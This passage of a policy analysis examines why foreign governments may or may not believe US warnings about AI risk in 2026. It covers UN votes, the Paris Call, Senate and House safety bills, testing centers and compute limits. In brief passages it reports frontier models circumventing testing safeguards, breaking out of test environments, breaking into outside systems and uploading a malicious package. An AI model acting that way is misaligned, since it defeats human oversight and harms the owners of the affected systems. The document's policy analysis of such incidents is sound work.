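The United States opposed even the panel when the General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, the Associated Press reported. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor. The American delegation argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate, an objection to who would govern AI that it could make without denying that AI was dangerous.

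On September 21, the day before Trump's UN speech, leaders published a joint appeal for control of frontier models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, including Finland and Norway, plus the European Commission. They wanted mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee the models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). AFP's report, in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), described the measures as binding.

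The leaders explained in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that they were acting because capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and other American companies had disclosed very similar behavior over the summer. The leaders seem to have believed those disclosures, and they drew a much stronger conclusion from them than Trump did.

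Gold called the White House and its allies "lonely" in insisting that American AI development must accelerate without government ground rules. The other governments' complaints at the UN varied. Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva attacked technology companies for running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its panel. South Korean President Lee Jae Myung was more concerned that the benefits would be shared unevenly, and planned a global AI hub to bring together international organizations, development banks, companies and researchers.

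The Security Council discussed AI and international security on September 23, in the session France had organized. AFP expected the Chinese developer DeepSeek to take part alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. If all three attended, governments could hear directly from companies on both sides of the US-China rivalry. Either the United States or China could still block binding action by vetoing a Council resolution.

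At the General Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres compared AI with nuclear weapons, saying that Cold War rivals had recognized the need to manage a shared existential risk. He proposed an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. On November 23 he gave governments a year to develop one, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Four days earlier, Trump had told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Guterres cannot make Washington or the companies meet his goal.

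### The Paris Call

On November 9 France brought together a smaller group, this time including companies. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

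The signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) states their aim as AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The text published as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also describes AI as an unprecedented driver of economic, scientific and social progress. This language is closer to the optimism of the 2025 Paris summit than to the September appeal.

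The list of companies that signed the Paris Call is more unusual than its text. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it six weeks after making similar promises in the White House Accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. Foreign governments can evidently get voluntary commitments from some American developers without the US government's involvement. Those commitments would mean less if Washington told a company to stop cooperating, as it had in September with Britain's testers.

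### Doubts about Washington, and about the danger

The main initiatives differ in what their sponsors wanted and how the United States reacted.

| Initiative | Who joined or proposed it | American position | Reason its sponsors gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Members approved by 117 countries | Voted against | Independent assessment of AI |
| Leaders' appeal | 21 countries and the European Commission | Trump rejected international control the next day | Models evading safeguards |
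| Shared open models | Proposed by France | Outside the plan by design | Dependence on great powers |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Did not sign | Safe and widely available AI |
| UN risk framework | Proposed by Guterres | Opposes global governance | A shared existential risk |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | Opposes international guardrails | Loss of control |

Only the French proposal is openly a hedge against foreign power. The leaders' appeal, Guterres's framework and Burnham's compact all rest on the claim that AI is dangerous. These governments repeated the warnings about AI more forcefully than Washington did, so the American reversals probably had not persuaded them that the warnings were false.

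But their alarm doesn't show that they trust American warnings. British officials relied on their own institute, and the leaders of the September appeal pointed to incidents that companies had disclosed. Both groups might have reached the same view if no American official had said anything since January 2025. A government with good evidence of its own has little need to decide whether Bessent or Trump is right about AI, so it's hard to tell from its behavior which of them it believes.

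The evidence of lost trust in American promises is stronger, but still mixed. Britain had a concrete grievance in September, but it lobbied for renewed access and kept relying on American models. France had less access to lose, yet it made the more radical proposal. Schmidt's research on treaties implies that the government that lost more should have reacted more strongly. That France went further suggests that its older wish for technological independence matters more than Trump's changes of mind about AI.

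Allies also have many reasons unrelated to AI policy to hedge against dependence on the United States. A European minister who remembers the tariffs and the talk of annexing Greenland might want a non-American model even if Washington had tested every frontier system under the same rules since 2023. The disputes over Anthropic's models and Britain's testers gave such a minister a specific example of the risks of dependence.

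## What would make American warnings more believable?

The best way for Washington to make its AI warnings more believable is to publish evidence that foreign experts can check, because a sound test result stays valid even if the president changes his mind about AI. A lasting law would do more than published evidence to make Washington's promises believable.

### Costly signals in AI

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, using the same four kinds of cost as Quek's experiments. A government ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing AI models, and it sinks costs when it builds large test facilities. Accounting for the chips in data centers is an installment cost, because the work goes on for years. Investing in more interpretable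 models is a reducible cost, because the government may recover part of it later.

The Trump administration has relied mostly on public commitments, which are easily broken. Biden's signals were also easy to reverse. According to CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), Daniels published an opinion piece about Biden's AI order in December 2023, stressing the importance of clear signals. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

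CSET also cautioned that signals sent at the same time can contradict each other, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Both problems arose in 2026, when Bessent warned about AI while Trump mocked such warnings, and Anthropic bore most of the cost of the June export controls.

Later work casts more doubt on what costly signals can achieve. Patell and Guest point out that AI could make a country so rich and powerful that penalties that look large today would no longer deter it. They suggest combining many measures, possibly including an escrow arrangement in which the United States would forfeit assets if it broke its word. But they were studying a promise not to use overwhelming power against other countries, which is about the hardest promise to make believable. To accept a warning, foreign officials need only decide whether Washington means it and whether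 the evidence is good.

Five measures could help, at very different costs.

| Measure | Cost to the United States | How easily Washington could reverse it | What a foreign government could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law requiring safety reviews | Slower releases and more work for companies | Repeal needs Congress, but officials can enforce it weakly | The text, the budget, and any delayed models |
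| Protected testing center | Less control over embarrassing findings | Hard if the protection is in a statute | Whether it criticizes American companies |
| Joint testing | Early access for foreigners | Easily, by withholding the next model | Almost everything, for the countries taking part |
| Published incidents and test evidence | Exposed weaknesses | It can stop publishing, but can't take evidence back | The evidence itself |
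| Verified limits on computing power | Slower progress and inspections of data centers | It can withdraw, but inspectors would notice | Chips at known sites, though perhaps not at hidden ones |

### Would Congress require safety reviews?

On September 29, the day Trump signed the White House Accord, Democratic Senator Mark Warner tried to get the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act through the Senate by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), but his objection doesn't show that most senators opposed the bill. Warner said he would keep pushing it, but no frontier safety bill had become law by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

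The Secure AI Development Act, which Warner had introduced in July, shows more clearly what reviews he wants. It would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency their weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Trump's June order lets the government examine models for longer, up to 30 days, but only if the company agrees. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* lists no cosponsors for Warner's bill.

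The minimum fine under the July bill would be $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which a company with billions in revenue might choose to pay. An older Senate bill, described in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, has a minimum ten times as high. That bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, since September 2025.

The choice of tester also matters abroad. Beijing might take a mandatory review by the National Security Agency as proof that Washington fears AI-assisted hacking. But it would also notice that the agency, which spies on foreign networks, was getting every new American model three weeks early.

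Senators from both parties have tried other approaches. In September, Republican John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, but it too was blocked (Anadolu Agency, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Senate negotiators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Their draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further, with a permanent ban on superintelligence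 and a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

### The December bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed proposals that were before Congress by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

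Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent organizations. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before the companies used them internally. It would also require developers to meet government safety standards.

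The SAFE draft also deals with loss of control more directly than any federal measure so far. The testing center could limit how fast a company's models improve and require the company to keep people meaningfully involved in oversight. In practice, these powers would let the center forbid fully automated AI research.

The SAFE draft is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, had released an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Republican Jay Obernolte led the original FRONTIER Act, whose July text appears in Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), but he has not formally joined the revised version.

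Any of these would outlast a change of president if Congress passed it, but enforcement could still change overnight. A Commerce Secretary with the power to block a model can decide never to use it, and Congress can cut a regulator's budget. Licensing is somewhat sturdier, since a model stays off the market until somebody approves it, though a lenient administration could approve everything. State laws would give foreign governments some assurance, as California's and New York's rules would remain in force even if federal officials lost interest.

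The SAFE draft would give other governments little new US conduct to observe for most of Trump's term. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after passage. If Trump signed it in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, six months before the next president takes office.

Trump could also veto any of these bills, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. But if he signed one after telling foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", they would have reason to think that something had alarmed him. They would also have to consider the simpler explanation that he was responding to voters.

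### A testing center that can criticize American companies

The federal testing center would be more credible if the White House gave up control over what it publishes. That would be harder than increasing the center's funding, but more money alone would not make the center much more credible. Matching the British institute's funding would take about $80 million a year, which is very little for the US government.

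A statute could require the center to publish its results by a deadline, withholding only details that would help attackers. It could also give the director a fixed term, although that would protect the director only if the courts upheld limits on the president's power to fire officials. Congress has at least considered giving the center a basis in statute. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a House discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on the center.

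Foreign officials learn little about the center's independence from its reports on Chinese models, because the administration wants to promote American ones. They would learn much more from an unfavorable report on a popular American model, especially if the center published it before the company had fixed the problem.

The government also needs to publish its reasons for restricting a model. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that oversight of frontier models was unpredictable and that the standards for judging them were opaque (Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). If senators can't tell why the government restricts one model and not another, foreign officials probably can't either.

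### Testing with other governments

Joint testing would let foreign experts see the evidence as American experts collect it. The United States could build on its existing work with Britain and the international network of testing institutes.

The fall dispute over British access showed how easily Washington can interrupt such work. Washington could make future access more dependable by agreeing to give several months' notice before ending it, or by promising partners access to a model on the same day American agencies get it. A notice period would still depend on Washington keeping its promise, but a breach would be obvious within days.

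Britain may not be the most persuasive partner, however. Its government already believes AI is dangerous, and other countries regard it as close to Washington. A skeptical government would find it harder to dismiss a finding confirmed by testers in India or Brazil. Chinese participation would be the most convincing, but American agencies are unlikely to show unreleased models to a rival's experts. The two countries could instead run the same test on their own models and exchange the results, though neither could be sure the other had reported everything.

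### Publishing incidents and test results

Once the US government publishes a test that others can repeat, a later administration can stop releasing new evidence but can't take back what foreign experts already have.

There is some evidence that this works. Soon after American companies disclosed that models had broken out of test environments, Chinese regulators described such cases too, and the leaders who signed the September appeal cited similar behavior. Both groups took the behavior seriously without needing Trump's endorsement.

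Incident reports would be easier to compare if governments agreed on what counts as an incident. Warner's July bill defines a safety incident broadly, as an event that materially raises the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment (Office of Sen. Warner (2026)). Nobody has to be hurt, so Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package to a public repository would probably count. A definition like this could also help the staff of the US-China incident channel decide when to send an alert.

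Under the July bill, companies would have to submit to testing but could choose whether to report incidents (Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026)). Voluntary reporting lets a company disclose only the incidents that make it look careful. A coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute complained in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The coalition asked for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

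### Checking limits on computing power

A limit on the computing power used to train AI would be a much stronger signal than a report, because the United States would give up some of its own progress. It would also be the hardest measure to verify.

A rival would need to know that the American systems it could see were within the limit and that there were no hidden ones. Patell and Guest think ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Most American officials would hesitate to give Beijing that information about the country's data centers.

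Inspectors would also have to watch continuously. The largest clusters could reach the reporting threshold in Biden's order in less than two weeks, so an inspector who visited monthly could miss an entire training run. Controls built into the chips might enforce a limit without constant visits, but the technology could take several years to develop, according to a proposal that Patell and Guest cite. Better training methods would weaken any fixed limit too, since developers could get more capable models from the same computing power.

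Even counting chips has proved difficult. According to Hashim and colleagues, Elizabeth Warren challenged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a Senate hearing on December 3 over his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, which lawmakers suspect of diverting them to China. If an American company's account of its shipments is in dispute, a foreign government has reason to want its own records.

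The form of the limit would matter as much as the checks. Beijing would probably see a freeze at present levels as another attempt to lock in the American lead. An American offer to slow down first would be more convincing but far harder to defend at home.

### Warnings from companies and scientists

Companies know their models best, and they too can make warnings more believable by acting against their own interests. Anthropic gave up sales when it held Mythos back, and it embarrassed itself by disclosing that its models had broken into outside systems. A developer's account of its model's failures deserves more trust than its account of the model's power, which may also serve as advertising.

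A rival may still assume that the American government is behind what an American company says. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. The US government reinforced that view in 2026 when it told companies which customers could use their models.

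Joint action by competitors would be more striking than another open letter. A House amendment proposed in June would give antitrust protection to companies that agree to delay or limit AI releases to reduce security risks, provided they first notify the Attorney General in writing (House Rules Committee (2026)). If several rivals gave up revenue together, foreign officials would have good evidence that the companies were worried. But officials might also suspect a cartel or a private government request.

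Independent scientists have less to gain commercially from their warnings than AI companies do, though many depend on those companies for funding or access to models. The UN scientific panel's warnings would be hard to dismiss as American propaganda because Washington voted against the panel. But the panel would still need companies to show it unreleased models, and governments that dislike its findings can question how its members were chosen. Officials in Beijing may be most persuaded by Chinese researchers who have repeated an American test on Chinese models.

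### Objections

Opponents of binding rules worry that Congress would write today's mistakes into law. The danger is real, because a threshold based on computing power can become outdated within a few years. Congress could reduce that risk by fixing the duty to test and publish while letting an agency update the tests and thresholds, but a later administration could change any decision left to the agency. For credibility, it is probably best to make the publication duty rigid and the technical details flexible, because outsiders can easily see whether an agency has published something.

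In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Warner argues that the United States can have stronger safeguards without losing the race to China, though others fear that rivals would keep racing while American companies waited for approval. The evidence supports him on short reviews, because the best open models are at least four months behind on hacking skills and a 21-day review would use up less than a fifth of that lead. Limits on how fast models may improve could erase much more of American companies' lead, and a rival would gain from cheating, so these limits, unlike reviews, need verification.

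Disclosure can help attackers, as CSET also recognized. Developers can fix a software flaw before anyone publishes the details, as they did with some of the flaws Mythos found. Biology has no equivalent of a patch, so American testers may never be able to publish their best evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon, and will have to show it privately to a few foreign experts instead. Most governments will therefore still find warnings about biological weapons harder to check than warnings about software flaws.

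Finally, a government should be free to change its mind when the evidence changes, and none of these measures has to prevent that. Washington could keep most of its flexibility by publishing the evidence behind each major change. After the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, it could have waited for developers to fix the flaws and then released the prompts that had worried it. Foreign testers could then have tried the same prompts on the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 to see whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.
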